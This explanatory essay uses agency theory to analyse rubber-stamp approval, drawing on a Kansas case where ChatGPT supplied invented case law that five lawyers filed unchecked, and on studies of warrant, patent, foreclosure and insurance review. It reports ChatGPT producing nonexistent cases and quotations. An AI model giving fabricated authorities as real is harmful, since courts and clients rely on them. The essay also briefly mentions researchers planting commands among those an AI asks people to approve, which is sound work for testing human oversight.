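# Signing Without Reading: Principal-Agent Problems in Professional Oversight and in Delegation to AI

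## What goes wrong when a professional signs work they have not read?

A principal-agent problem arises when one person relies on another to do something and cannot see well enough how they do it. Much professional work adds a third person who must approve the result before it takes effect, as when an advisor signs a student's form, a partner signs a brief, or a judge signs a warrant. This approval should protect the people who depend on the work, but approvers often sign without learning enough to judge it, which is commonly called rubber-stamping. Economists have studied delegation and monitoring closely since the 1970s, and their vocabulary fits a recent Kansas court case in which an AI system produced part of the unread work.

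### Five signatures in Kansas

Lexos Media IP, a company with patents on changing the cursor image on a web page, sued the retailer Overstock. Lexos's technical expert worked from only half of the agreed definition of "cursor image". In June 2025 Overstock asked the court to exclude him and to rule in its favour without a trial, because Lexos could not prove its case without him. Lexos answered both requests on July 7, 2025, and five of its lawyers signed both answers.

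Sandeep Seth, a patent lawyer with more than thirty years in practice, drafted the answer about the expert. In a sworn declaration filed with Lexos Media IP's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026), he described asking ChatGPT for case law twice. The first time, he asked for an argument that the expert's report should stand. The second time, he told it to write an order as a judge refusing Overstock's request, because he thought this would bring up the most relevant cases. He put most of its output into his drafts. He meant to check the citations before filing, but his mother and an aunt were dying at the time and he did not. He also told none of his co-counsel.

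The brief contained eleven faulty passages of legal authority. Several quotations appeared in no known decision. One case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist. The docket number given for it belonged to a Social Security appeal that Julie Robinson, the judge in the Lexos case, had presided over. Overstock's lawyers found the errors and listed them in a table with their reply.

On February 2, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas held in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* that five lawyers had broken Rule 11, the federal rule that makes signers responsible for what they file. None of them had verified the cited cases. Judge Robinson publicly admonished all five and fined four of them a total of $12,000.

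| Lawyer | Part in the filings | What he read before filing | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Drafted the answer about the expert and inserted ChatGPT's citations | His own draft, without checking the citations | $5,000 |
| Christopher Joe | Lead counsel and managing member of a Texas firm | Neither document | $3,000 |
| Kenneth Kula | Senior counsel at the same firm, busy with another motion, then on holiday abroad | Neither document | $3,000 |
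| David Cooper | Local counsel in Kansas, who filed the papers | Both in full, on the day they were due, without checking citations | $1,000 |
| Michael Doell | Associate at the Texas firm, who drafted other parts of one answer | Seth's draft, for exhibit numbers and typing errors | None |

The amounts depended on more than how much each man read. The judge gave weight to Cooper's admission that he had a duty to check, which Joe and Kula had not made. She spared Doell because his superiors had put him in an "untenable position". Nobody had told or expected him to question the research of a much more senior lawyer. Seth also lost his permission to appear in that court and had to report himself to the disciplinary authorities.

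Cooper's part is probably the most instructive, because he did read every page and no citation drew his attention. Earlier in the same case, he had noticed an incomplete citation in a draft, looked up the decision and corrected it. He could see that gap on the page, but an invented case with a volume number and a fluent quotation looks real until somebody checks the law reports. A supervisor can therefore rubber-stamp a document she has read with some care, if she skips the one check she needed to decide whether to approve it.

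### Two agency problems

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves handing over some decisions. The principal is the person or body whose aims the work should serve, here the client, Lexos. The agent does the delegated work, and in the disputed brief that was Seth. Between them stands the supervisor, who must approve what the agent has produced. Cooper, Joe and Kula all held that position by signing. (So did Doell on paper, though he had the formal right to object without any real power over the draft.)

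In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) analysed such chains as nested principal-agent relationships. In his model, the supervisor exists to obtain information about the agent that the principal lacks. She is therefore a principal to the drafter, because she depends on work she did not watch him do, and also an agent of the client and the court, who depend on her to check that work and cannot watch her do it.

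Drafting and checking each have their own agency problem, and a remedy for one may not fix the other. The Texas firm banned any use of AI to write court documents in order to address drafting. But the ban did not bind Seth, who worked elsewhere, and it gave Joe and Kula no reason to open the files.

Under Jensen and Meckling's definition, the court was not a principal, because it had hired nobody. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, used "principal" and "agent" more broadly, for almost any case in which one person's choice affects another who cannot fully observe it. He treated a careless driver as an agent and the person the driver injures as a principal, though he admitted that this sounds odd. In this broader sense the court is a principal, because its time and the soundness of its rulings depend on how carefully lawyers check their papers.

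In the Kansas case, Cooper's firm billed the Texas firm that had sent him the drafts, and the Texas firm paid. He was therefore vouching to the court for the work of the people who had hired him. There is no evidence in the record that the money swayed him, but his contract gave him no particular reason to challenge the drafts.

### Hidden actions, hidden types and agency costs

Moral hazard is an agent's temptation to act against the principal's interest when the principal cannot see what the agent does. The term comes from insurance, where people with full cover may grow careless. According to the Nobel Prize organisation's popular account of contract theory (Nobel Prize, 2016), the problem arises only when the parties' interests conflict and nobody can perfectly observe what the insured person does. Full insurance would cause no trouble if everyone were equally careful with or without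 cover, or if the insurer could see each careless act and refuse to pay for it.

Both conditions held in Kansas, for Seth as drafter and for the men who signed after him. Looking up cases takes time, most of the benefit goes to the client and the court, and no one sees whether it happened.

Arrow added the condition that the result must depend partly on something besides the agent's action. Otherwise the principal could infer the action from the result. Review easily meets this condition, because a brief by a competent colleague will usually cause no trouble even without a second check. A trouble-free filing is therefore weak evidence that the co-signers read it, and they can sign unread work for years and look no different from lawyers who read everything.

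Adverse selection arises when the principal does not know what type of agent he is dealing with. Unlike moral hazard, which concerns what the agent does, this problem exists before any work begins. If an insurer charges everyone the same premium, people at high risk buy more cover, because they know their own risk and the insurer does not. Similarly, an advisor known for signing anything may attract the students whose work is least likely to pass a careful reading.

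Arrow preferred the terms "hidden action" and "hidden information" because the insurance terms, "moral hazard" and "adverse selection", fit only special cases. Hidden information is also broader than hidden type, since it covers any relevant fact that the agent knows and the principal doesn't, such as where Seth got his citations.

The distinction affects what a supervisor can safely take on trust, because a reputation is decent evidence about someone's type but much poorer evidence about whether they checked a particular page. Cooper had some protection against a bad type, because he understood the Texas lawyers to have long experience of patent litigation, and Seth had never been sanctioned. The judge did not find that this reputation was false. The failure was in what a lawyer with a good record did, unseen, during a terrible few weeks.

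Jensen and Meckling's name for the total price of delegation is agency cost, and they defined it as the sum of three items:

- monitoring costs, which the principal bears to watch and restrain the agent;
- bonding costs, which the agent bears to guarantee his own conduct;
- the residual loss, which remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best.

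In the Kansas case, almost nobody spent anything on monitoring. Bonding came late, when Cooper promised never again to sign another firm's brief without checking every citation, which will take him hours each time. The residual loss was large. Overstock and the court had spent time on authorities that did not exist, and after the judge struck the bad material, only three case citations remained in the answer about the expert.

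Agency cost is a sum, so a supervisor who skips her review does not eliminate it. She does less monitoring but accepts a larger expected residual loss. Much of that loss may fall on other people, which is part of what makes the practice tempting. Jensen and Meckling wrote about company managers and shareholders, but they noted that the same problem exists at every level of every organisation, including universities.

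### What a signature is for

The law on court papers is unusually explicit that one purpose of a signature is to certify the signer's knowledge. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991), under the wording of Rule 11 then in force, that a signer certifies that she has read the document and made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law.

A signature also makes a particular person responsible. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), Justice Scalia wrote that the signer cannot leave the judgement to a trusted subordinate or a partner, and that the lawyer should understand that the filing is not a "team effort" but "in the last analysis yours alone".

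Finally, a signature lets other people rely on the work without repeating it. In the Kansas court, visiting lawyers must file papers through a local member of the bar, whose name gives the filing "a presumption of legitimacy", a phrase Judge Robinson took from an Oklahoma decision.

*The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) traces the practice of lawyers signing court documents to the English courts of equity in the time of Thomas More. A lawyer's signature then showed only that the litigant had consulted a lawyer and that the document was in proper form. The idea that the signer also vouches for the merits apparently emerged in the 1800s. Richmond complains that lawyers too often treat signing as "a rote task". One reason may be that signing still takes only a second, even though a signature now means much more.

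When a professional signs work that nobody has read, the signer is still responsible for it, as the fines show, but the signature falsely certifies that the work was checked. Most of the damage comes from other people relying on that signature, because they check less themselves when they believe someone has already checked. They would have been more careful with an unsigned draft. Anyone looking at the Lexos papers could reasonably have supposed that five lawyers had vouched for every citation. Apart from the drafter, one had read the papers through, one had tidied them, and none had looked up a case.

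Cooper argued that it was reasonable to rely on experienced colleagues. The judge disagreed, because the duty to inquire cannot be delegated. Cooper's argument does make some economic sense, since nobody gains when five lawyers look up the same eleven authorities. But if one person does the checking, that person's signature is the one the court needs. Rule 11 requires only one lawyer to sign, and the judge pointed out that Joe and Kula could have left their names off. Cooper could not, because the local rules required his signature.

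### What an unread signature lets through

Tirole's list of three-level hierarchies includes one made up of the economics profession, the Ph.D. adviser and the Ph.D. student. Suppose a doctoral student brings his adviser a form that lists his completed courses, proposes examiners for his thesis, and confirms that an ethics committee has cleared his study. She signs it without reading it. Here the university is the principal, the adviser is the supervisor and the student is the agent.

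The form may contain an honest error. Perhaps the student has counted a seminar that does not meet the methods requirement, and he will find out in his final term. He wanted a correct form as much as the university did, so their interests do not conflict, and rewards or threats would help only by making him more careful. A clerk with the rulebook could catch the mistake if the advisor does not. Much of the Kansas case was also honest error, since the judge accepted that Seth had not set out to deceive anyone, and he evidently wanted real cases. But his shortcut was moral hazard, because it saved him effort at a risk to others who could not see him take it, and both kinds of failure ended up in the same paragraphs.

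A form with no mistakes in it may still reflect the agent's own preferences. The student has proposed the three most lenient examiners in the department, all of them eligible. The advisor would not notice this by proofreading. She would have to consider who else could have served and whom she would have picked, which no clerk can do for her. Arrow observed that professors judge students on criteria that nobody could have stated in advance. If the advisor does not apply those criteria, the student has in effect chosen his own examination, because the university has no written rules that could replace her judgement.

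The last possibility is deliberate abuse, where the student never applied for ethical clearance but ticks the box because he knows his advisor signs forms without reading them. He will make the form look ordinary and give it to her when she is in a hurry. If the lie is discovered, he can say that she approved the form. Careful reading would not help her much, since a false tick looks like a true one. To catch the lie, she would have to ask the ethics committee, just as Cooper would have had to check the law reports.

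Tirole was concerned with a supervisor who has the relevant information and covers for the agent. In his basic model she gets that information without effort, and the problem arises when she and the agent can trade favours that the principal cannot see. In his starkest example, her reports then become worthless, and the principal would do better not to employ her. An advisor's signature is also worthless if she never checks, even without collusion. She would have signed the form whether or not the committee had cleared the study, so the university cannot learn from her signature whether it had.

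## How can anyone tell whether a review took place?

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether a review took place. Suppose an advisor's signature is on every form in the university's files from the past ten years. She may never have read any of them, or she may have sent so many students away in her first year that nobody has since brought her a form she would refuse. The files would look the same in both cases.

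In both cases the advisor is a rubber stamp, meaning only that she almost never refuses, whether or not she has read what she approves. In the first case she is powerless, because her students make the decisions even though she has the right to refuse. In the second she is powerful, because the possibility of a refusal keeps her students from proposing anything she would dislike. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole similarly warned in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) that anyone who counts how often a boss in a firm overrules her staff must correct for self-censorship, since staff drop the ideas they expect her to reject.

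Mistaking an influential supervisor for a powerless one, or the reverse, causes trouble. A supervisor whose agents already anticipate her wishes may be embarrassed that she rarely refuses anything and start rejecting sound proposals to show that she reviews them. Her agents then learn that they gain nothing by tailoring their work to her. Conversely, a university that trusts a powerless advisor to catch problems may take too little care over which students it admits.

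Even a powerful rubber stamp may not have read the form in front of her. The strict advisor could stop reading forms in her second year and still keep her students honest until one of them tested her. Evidence about whether the prospect of review restrains her students may therefore not show whether she reviewed a given form, or vice versa.

### Three minutes for a search warrant

American police usually need a judge's permission to search a home. An officer sets out the facts in a sworn statement, or affidavit, and the judge decides whether they amount to probable cause, which is roughly a reasonable belief that a crime has happened and that the search will turn up evidence of it. Nobody represents the resident. The judge is the supervisor, the officer is the agent, and the public is the principal.

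*Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), the largest study of judges' warrant decisions, examined about 33,500 applications that Utah police sent to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually. Julie Jonas, a law professor, told CBS News in *How does a search warrant get approved?* that this did not surprise her, because judges tend to believe that the police have done their job. Officers also have good reason to send only applications that will pass, so the 98% approval rate could result from judges' trust in the police or from officers' choice of applications.

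The researchers could go further because Utah's electronic warrant system records, to the second, when a judge first opens an affidavit and when she decides. They know of no other state that records the moment of opening. The time between opening and decision is the most she can have spent reviewing the affidavit, because it also includes clicking, any editing of the warrant and any interruption, as they explained in the *Proof Over Precedent* podcast episode "Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants?" (2026).

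| Outcome | Reviews | Fastest tenth took less than | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

*Times are in minutes and seconds. The means leave out seventeen reviews that lasted more than sixty hours.*

About three minutes, the median review time, may be long enough. The median affidavit ran to 979 words, which would take just over four minutes to read at the typical adult speed for non-fiction of about 238 words a minute. But about half of a typical affidavit is standard wording and an account of the officer's career. The facts of the case had a median length of 465 words, or about two minutes' reading. A judge who spent the median time on the median affidavit could therefore have read all the facts at an ordinary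 pace, with less than a minute left to think and enter a decision. The judges the researchers spoke to disagreed about whether three minutes was enough, but nearly all were troubled that one review in ten took a minute or less.

Court officials offered innocent explanations for quick approvals in The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* (2018). A judge may be rereading an application she sent back for one correction, or reading one of several warrants that rest on the same facts. De Figueiredo and colleagues tested both ideas. Excluding resubmissions raised the median approval time by three seconds, while excluding affidavits that closely matched another one lowered it by about twelve. Excluding requests for blood tests in drink-driving cases, which are short and urgent, raised the median only to 3:11.

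Their best-known result is that review time had almost no correlation with the length of the affidavit. The coefficient was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This figure deserves less weight than it tends to get. Some approvals took more than forty hours, presumably because a judge left the document open, and a few such cases can hide a correlation. When the researchers controlled for the type of warrant, the district, the time and the judge's background, each extra 600 words was associated with about one extra minute of review. This suggests that judges did respond to length, although 600 words a minute is a very fast reading speed.

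The approvals that took a minute or less are better evidence. After setting aside drink-driving cases and resubmissions, the researchers had 1,863 of them. The median affidavit in this group was 1,008 words long, slightly longer than for approved warrants in general, so the judges' speed does not seem to be explained by having little to read. The comparison is a little unfair, since the general figure includes the short drink-driving forms. One affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of dense facts in support of a night-time "no-knock" search, in which police enter without announcing themselves. The judge approved it in 46 seconds, which would require reading about 3,500 words a minute. In another case, an officer had filled in the form wrongly, and after 39 seconds the judge issued a warrant to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" that did not name the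 phone's owner.

### The judges' reply

The Utah judiciary disputed the study in a statement to KSL NewsRadio, quoted in *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (April 2026). The judiciary said that it had pointed out inaccurate data and problems with the method almost a year before publication, and that the authors had not made the corrections it suggested. It also said that the average in its own data was about twelve minutes per warrant.

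The twelve-minute mean does not contradict the study. KSL NewsRadio reported the study's three minutes as an average, but it is a median, so half of all reviews took less. A judge who opens an affidavit before dinner and approves it afterwards raises the mean but hardly changes the median. The study's mean was nine minutes without the seventeen longest reviews and almost twenty-three with them, so a mean of twelve is about what one would expect. The Salt Lake Tribune had found the same pattern in one year of the system's data, where the mean was about eight minutes but judges approved nearly 60% of the warrants in under three.

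The charge of inaccurate data is harder to assess, because the judiciary named no specific error in the statement as KSL quoted it. Some judges had told the researchers that the software logged them out in the middle of a review, and if the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded times would be too short. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, though they admitted that their copy of the data might not reveal it. The finding about very fast approvals stands for now, but the judiciary could settle much of the dispute by publishing its own median review time and the share of approvals that took less than a minute.

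Judges' own estimates are a poor substitute for such figures. James Blanch, a Salt Lake City judge, told The Salt Lake Tribune that he usually spent five to ten minutes on a warrant. That may be accurate, but the researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate their review times, and the judges they met were shocked to hear that any approval took less than a minute.

### What the officers do

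Utah's judges can approve most applications quickly and still stop some of them. They refused about 6% of first submissions and took more than twice as long to refuse an application as to approve one. This suggests that many of them slow down when something looks wrong, although writing down a reason for the refusal also takes time. De Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that the judges were not purely rubber-stamping and were probably stopping the worst applications.

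Approval rates also varied widely between judges, with some approving fewer than 80% of the applications they saw and others almost all of them. Several officers told the researchers that they had often held an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. They would have no reason to wait if every judge signed everything, so strict judges have some power over what officers send, though officers can avoid them by waiting for the next shift.

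This behaviour also distorts the approval rates. If officers take their weaker applications to lenient judges, who approve them anyway, the strict judges receive better applications and approve more of them than they otherwise would. The gap between the two groups' approval rates then understates the difference in how strict they are. This is an example of the problem Aghion and Tirole warned about.

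None of this shows how many warrants judges should have refused. The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several with little basis. In one, police got permission to take DNA from two people after finding a stolen gun under a car seat, without explaining what the DNA would prove. But probable cause is partly a matter of judgement, and the researchers had no agreed standard to apply to all 33,500 cases. They also could not compare approved affidavits with refused ones, because the state deletes the refused ones within weeks or months.

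Later court cases provide little more evidence. In 2018 Utah's court administrator told The Salt Lake Tribune that defence lawyers can challenge a warrant once a case reaches court. Such challenges are rare, and Blanch had seen two in six years. If police search a home and find nothing, there is usually no prosecution in which to challenge the warrant. When a reform was proposed in 2019, the courts responded that there was no evidence of judges violating anyone's rights (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019). But few of the people affected ever get the chance to produce such evidence, so its absence is weak reassurance.

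### What happens when reviewers get less time

Timestamps don't show whether a longer review would have changed any decision. The U.S. Patent Office offers something close to an experiment on this, because it gives examiners less time per application with each promotion to a higher pay grade.

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, so the patent office should grant one only for an invention that is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application meets this standard, so an examiner must grant the patent unless they can find and write down a reason to refuse. An examiner who runs out of time therefore ends up approving. The office sets the hours allowed for each application by technical field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by 10 to 15%. For an application in artificial intelligence, a GS-7 examiner gets 45.1 hours and a GS-14 examiner gets 23.4. For compound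 tools, a simpler field, they get 19.7 and 10.2.

Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used this rule in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* They collected 1.4 million applications that the office had decided by July 2012 and compared each examiner's grant rates at different grades. As an examiner moved from GS-7 to GS-14, her allotted hours fell by about half and her grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the controls. The office granted 68% of these applications. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that this share would fall by about 14 points if every examiner had as much time as those at GS-7.

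This design largely avoids the problem of self-censorship. Inventors write their applications before anyone has chosen an examiner, and the office then assigns the applications more or less at random within each technical group. A newly promoted examiner therefore sees much the same mix of good and bad applications as before. If she grants more of them, the way she reviews them has probably changed.

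A shortage of time explains the higher grant rates after promotion better than experience or independence does. Grant rates jumped at each promotion but did not keep climbing in between, as they likely would if experience made examiners more generous. At GS-14, they drifted down about two points by an examiner's fifth or sixth year in the grade. The last two promotions also let examiners sign some or all of their decisions without a colleague's approval, which might loosen standards on its own, but grant rates also rose after earlier promotions that did not give examiners this freedom. Examiners with fewer hours also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer objections that an invention was obvious, which are the most time-consuming objections to prepare.

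A higher grant rate does not by itself show worse decisions, since examiners with more time might be too strict. Frakes and Wasserman assumed that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. In support, they found that the patents an examiner granted after a promotion generally had fewer renewals and fewer citations from later patents. These are signs of low value, though, and a valid patent can be worthless.

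*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) uses a better test for drug patents, comparing American decisions with European ones. Drug companies almost always apply for the same patent in Europe, where the legal standards are similar and the examiners have a reputation for care. If the European office refuses a patent that an American examiner granted, the American may well have made a mistake.

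"Secondary" patents cover features such as the dose or the form of a capsule, and they can delay cheaper versions of a drug. After a promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary patents that Europe also allowed fell by roughly 10 percentage points. The study found no such fall for patents on active ingredients, where the search for earlier inventions is more straightforward. The effect of promotion was also stronger when the American examiner could not have seen the European office's search report.

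In 2010 the Patent Office gave every examiner two more hours per application, and the signs of validity for secondary patents improved. Examiners did not have to be promoted to get the extra time, so the improvement is hard to attribute to anything else.

The two studies are good evidence that patent examiners do review applications and that they review them less well when rushed. An examiner who never looked would make the same decisions with ten hours as with twenty. A study that found no effect of time would be harder to interpret, because the reviewers might be ignoring the work or might have more time than they need. The method gives only averages, so it cannot show whether anyone properly examined a particular patent.

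### Records that rule review out

Occasionally the numbers are so extreme, or the testimony so plain, that there is no need to argue about how long a proper review should take. After the American housing crash, mortgage companies seeking to repossess homes through the courts had to file affidavits in which an employee swore to personal knowledge of the borrower's account. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. A month with 21 eight-hour working days has 10,080 working minutes, so he had about one minute per document if he did nothing else.

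In a 2010 deposition for a case in Maine, Stephan agreed that when he signed an affidavit he knew only the borrower's name, the figures in it and whether he had authority to sign. His testimony is much stronger evidence than a timestamp because he described what he had and had not looked at. The practice became known as robo-signing. In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent company, reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses.

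Many of the borrowers had stopped paying, so the unread affidavits were often right about the debt. But Stephan's oath gave no further evidence that the company's figures were correct, just as an advisor's signature gives no further evidence that a form she never reads is correct.

The health insurer Cigna faced a similar accusation over denied claims. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna used a system to compare each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments the company accepted for it. If the two did not match, the system flagged the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed off the denials in batches. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said he could process fifty claims in ten seconds without opening a patient's file.

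When the doctors refused claims, they were approving the system's proposals to refuse them. A high refusal rate is therefore as ambiguous as a high approval rate, and the accusation depends mainly on the timing. At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors could have read a few claims carefully, but not most of them.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine procedures and prevented nobody from getting care, because the check came after treatment. Those points affect how much harm the system did, but they do not show that a doctor looked at the claims. Patients sued in federal court in California in July 2023. In 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the lawsuit and let others proceed, including the argument that the patients' insurance plans required a medical director to make these decisions. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs'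 alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not decide how the doctors had worked.

Evidence this clear usually comes out only when someone sues or leaks documents. It also reveals only the most extreme cases. A signer who skimmed each document for three minutes would leave records that are much less incriminating.

### Planted errors

Another way to test a review is to plant a known mistake in the work and see whether the reviewer finds it. Airport X-ray software does this by adding the image of a weapon to the scan of a real passenger's bag. Researchers have also planted commands among those that an AI system asks people to approve. The tester knows the right answer in advance, unlike the Utah researchers and the courts.

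The share of planted errors a reviewer catches is the audit probability (the chance that she examines a given piece of work at all) multiplied by the detection rate (the chance that she finds a fault when she does examine it). If she opens half the files and finds four-fifths of the faults in them, she catches 40%. She would also catch 40% if she opened every file and missed 60% of the faults. In the first case she needs a reason to open more files, and in the second she needs more time or better training, so it helps to have time records alongside the test to distinguish the two.

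Planting errors has difficulties. Someone has to remove a false warrant before the police act on it. If reviewers know that tests are coming, they may read more carefully, which helps the institution but makes it harder to learn how they normally work. The method also suits only clear mistakes. A law firm could plant an invented case in a draft brief and see who looks it up, but a university would find it much harder to test whether an advisor notices a lenient choice of examiners, because another careful advisor might have accepted it.

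## Why would a sensible supervisor approve without checking?

Some supervisors sign unread work because they are lazy or expect nobody to notice, but a conscientious supervisor may also do so if she decides that she would gain too little from reading it to justify the effort. Aghion and Tirole modelled this choice in their 1997 paper, partly with a thesis advisor and her student in mind.

Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overrule a decision, while real authority is effective control over it. An advisor who can refuse any thesis project has formal authority over the choice. If her student has studied the possible projects and she has not, she will probably accept whatever he suggests, which gives him the real authority.

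### The advisor and the student

Suppose the advisor and the student are choosing a project. The possible projects look alike at first, and some would turn out very badly, so anyone who has not studied them would rather start nothing than pick one blindly. In the simplest version of the model, only two are serious candidates. One would bring the advisor a gain of B and the other nothing. One, but not necessarily the same one, would bring the student a gain of b and the other nothing. Their congruence, α, is the probability that they prefer the same project.

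Each can make an effort to find out what the projects are worth. The advisor succeeds with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, and her effort costs her g_P(E). The student succeeds with probability e, at a cost of g_A(e). Both costs rise more and more steeply with effort. (The P stands for principal, because in this model the supervisor is herself the person whose aims the work should serve.)

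The outcome depends on who has learned what:

- If the advisor knows the projects, she chooses her favourite, whatever the student proposes.
- If only the student knows them, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. She cannot tell whether she would have chosen it, but it is worth αB to her on average, and a refusal would bring her nothing.
- If neither knows them, no project goes ahead.

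The advisor's expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E).

If she makes slightly more effort, she becomes a little more likely to know the projects and gain B. But in those extra cases she gives up what she would have got by relying on the student, which is αeB on average. She should stop when the difference between the two just equals the cost of a little more effort:

(1 − αe)B = g_P'(E).

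The supervisor checks more when she has more at stake. She checks less when the student is likely to have done his homework and to want what she wants, because this gives her a reason not to read his work.

The student's knowledge affects the outcome only when the advisor has none, because otherwise she decides. He therefore works until

(1 − E)b = g_A'(e).

The subordinate makes more effort when he has more to gain from getting his way, and less when his supervisor is more likely to overrule him. By contrast, in models where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with cheating on taxes, more checking makes people behave better.

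### What overload does

For example, let B = b = 1 and α = 0.6, and let the effort cost be cE²/2 for the advisor and 1.5e²/2 for the student. The two conditions become 1 − 0.6e = cE and 1 − E = 1.5e. A higher c means that the same amount of attention costs the advisor more. Raising c from 2 to 8 has the same effect on each student as giving the advisor four students instead of one, if she divides her attention equally and her cost depends on her total effort.

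| | Advisor with time (c = 2) | Overloaded advisor (c = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she learns what the projects are worth (E) | 0.375 | 0.079 |
| Chance that the student learns it (e) | 0.417 | 0.614 |
| She chooses the project herself | 37.5% | 7.9% |
| She approves unread a project she would have chosen | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| She approves unread a project she would not have chosen | 10.4% | 22.6% |
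| No project goes ahead | 36.5% | 35.5% |
| Her benefit before the cost of effort | 0.531 | 0.418 |
| Cost of her effort | 0.141 | 0.025 |
| Her net payoff | 0.391 | 0.393 |

*Figures are rounded.*

The overloaded advisor approves more than twice as many projects that she would not have chosen, yet her net payoff barely changes. The student makes up for her absence by working harder, because he now expects to get his way. If his effort had stayed at 0.417, her payoff would have fallen to about 0.285.

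But her net payoff includes the effort she saves. Aghion and Tirole can count that as a gain because their supervisor works for herself. A university that wants good thesis projects and doesn't bear the advisor's effort would look at the benefit before effort is subtracted, and that benefit falls by about a fifth. Overload can therefore harm the people a supervisor acts for without harming her.

Aghion and Tirole find that some overload is always optimal for a supervisor who works for herself. By overload they mean that one more employee would reduce the firm's profit if everyone's behaviour stayed the same. The firm should hire that employee anyway, because the supervisor then has less attention for each person and all of them show more initiative.

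A boss with a full diary can convince employees that she will leave them alone more easily than one who hires fewer people and promises to do so. Employees have little reason to believe that promise, since a boss with a free afternoon will be tempted to look into their projects and overrule them. The two economists remark that she would do better to commit herself to playing golf, if she could.

This argument suits research groups and product teams better than courts. A firm may gain a lot when its engineers look for new products on their own initiative, but it is harder to see what a court gains when lawyers know nobody will look up their citations.

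Rewards for measurable success also reduce checking. An employee with a bonus is more likely to find a good proposal, and his boss has less to gain from checking it. The business historian Alfred Chandler observed that General Electric's head office in the 1980s managed its mature businesses largely through budgets and bonuses but took a close interest in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. Aghion and Tirole use the effect of rewards on checking to explain this difference.

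The model also has solutions in which the supervisor studies a few agents closely, who then show little initiative, and ignores the rest. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) describes a different model, in which concentrating attention is the best policy even though everyone in the organisation wants the same thing. Workers in this model have to coordinate their tasks. A worker whom the others follow closely can respond to news in his own area, which makes it more useful to follow him, while a worker whom nobody follows has to stick to the plan, so there is little to learn by watching him. When attention is scarce, the organisation therefore does better to follow a few tasks closely and leave the others to fixed rules, even if all the tasks are equally important.

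### Does being ignored really make people work harder?

Overload hurts the advisor so little because the student responds to neglect by working harder. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, doubt that people always react this way. They point out that Apple's designers often described Steve Jobs's constant interventions as motivating, even though he once asked for fifty versions of a cardboard box before approving one.

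In their model, the employee looks for an idea, and the manager then investigates what it would be worth to each of them. Her investigation may lead her to reject an idea he would have enjoyed, which discourages him, as in the earlier model. But she may also find that the idea would have been bad for both of them. If the ideas she rejects would, on the whole, have hurt him too, her checking makes his work more valuable to him, so he puts more effort into it.

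A student choosing between two workable topics may be glad if his advisor leaves him alone. He will probably want the advisor's attention if his experiment has a flaw that would take two years to show, because spotting it early would save him that time. The effect of a supervisor's inattention on an agent's effort therefore depends partly on whether the supervisor mostly blocks what the agent wants to do or mostly protects him from mistakes.

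### Deadlines and shared responsibility

Urgency makes unread approval more attractive because reading delays the benefits. Suppose the advisor can start reading only when a proposal arrives, and the project stops being useful on a fixed date. Approving it at once gives her, on average, 0.6 of the daily benefit of her favourite project. If a day's reading gives her a one-in-ten chance of finding out which project is better, it raises her expected benefit by 0.04 (0.1 × 0.4) for each day that remains. Ignoring interest, this gain equals the 0.6 lost to a day's delay when fifteen days remain. She should therefore approve any project with a shorter useful life without reading the proposal.

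Aghion and Tirole give the example of external members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept a thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. Company directors are in much the same position when they receive the annual report. In both cases the supervisor could have started earlier, so the deadline explains the unread approval but doesn't fully excuse it.

Adding supervisors may not help. Suppose n co-owners share the return equally, and it is enough for one of them to learn which project is best. Each then checks until

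(1 − E)^(n−1) × (1 − αe)B/n = g_P'(E).

The left-hand side is smaller than before because each co-owner receives only 1/n of the benefit, and because her effort makes no difference if another co-owner has already found the answer.

With five co-owners and the earlier figures (c = 2), each co-owner has only about a 6% chance of learning what the projects are worth. The chance that at least one of them learns this is 25%, compared with 37.5% for a single owner. The student's effort rises to 0.50, and about 15% of the time the group approves, unread, a project it would not have chosen.

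This result depends on how much effort checking takes. If a quick look takes no effort but a thorough one is impossible, extra people do help. Five people who each have a 10% chance of finding the answer at a glance have a 41% chance between them.

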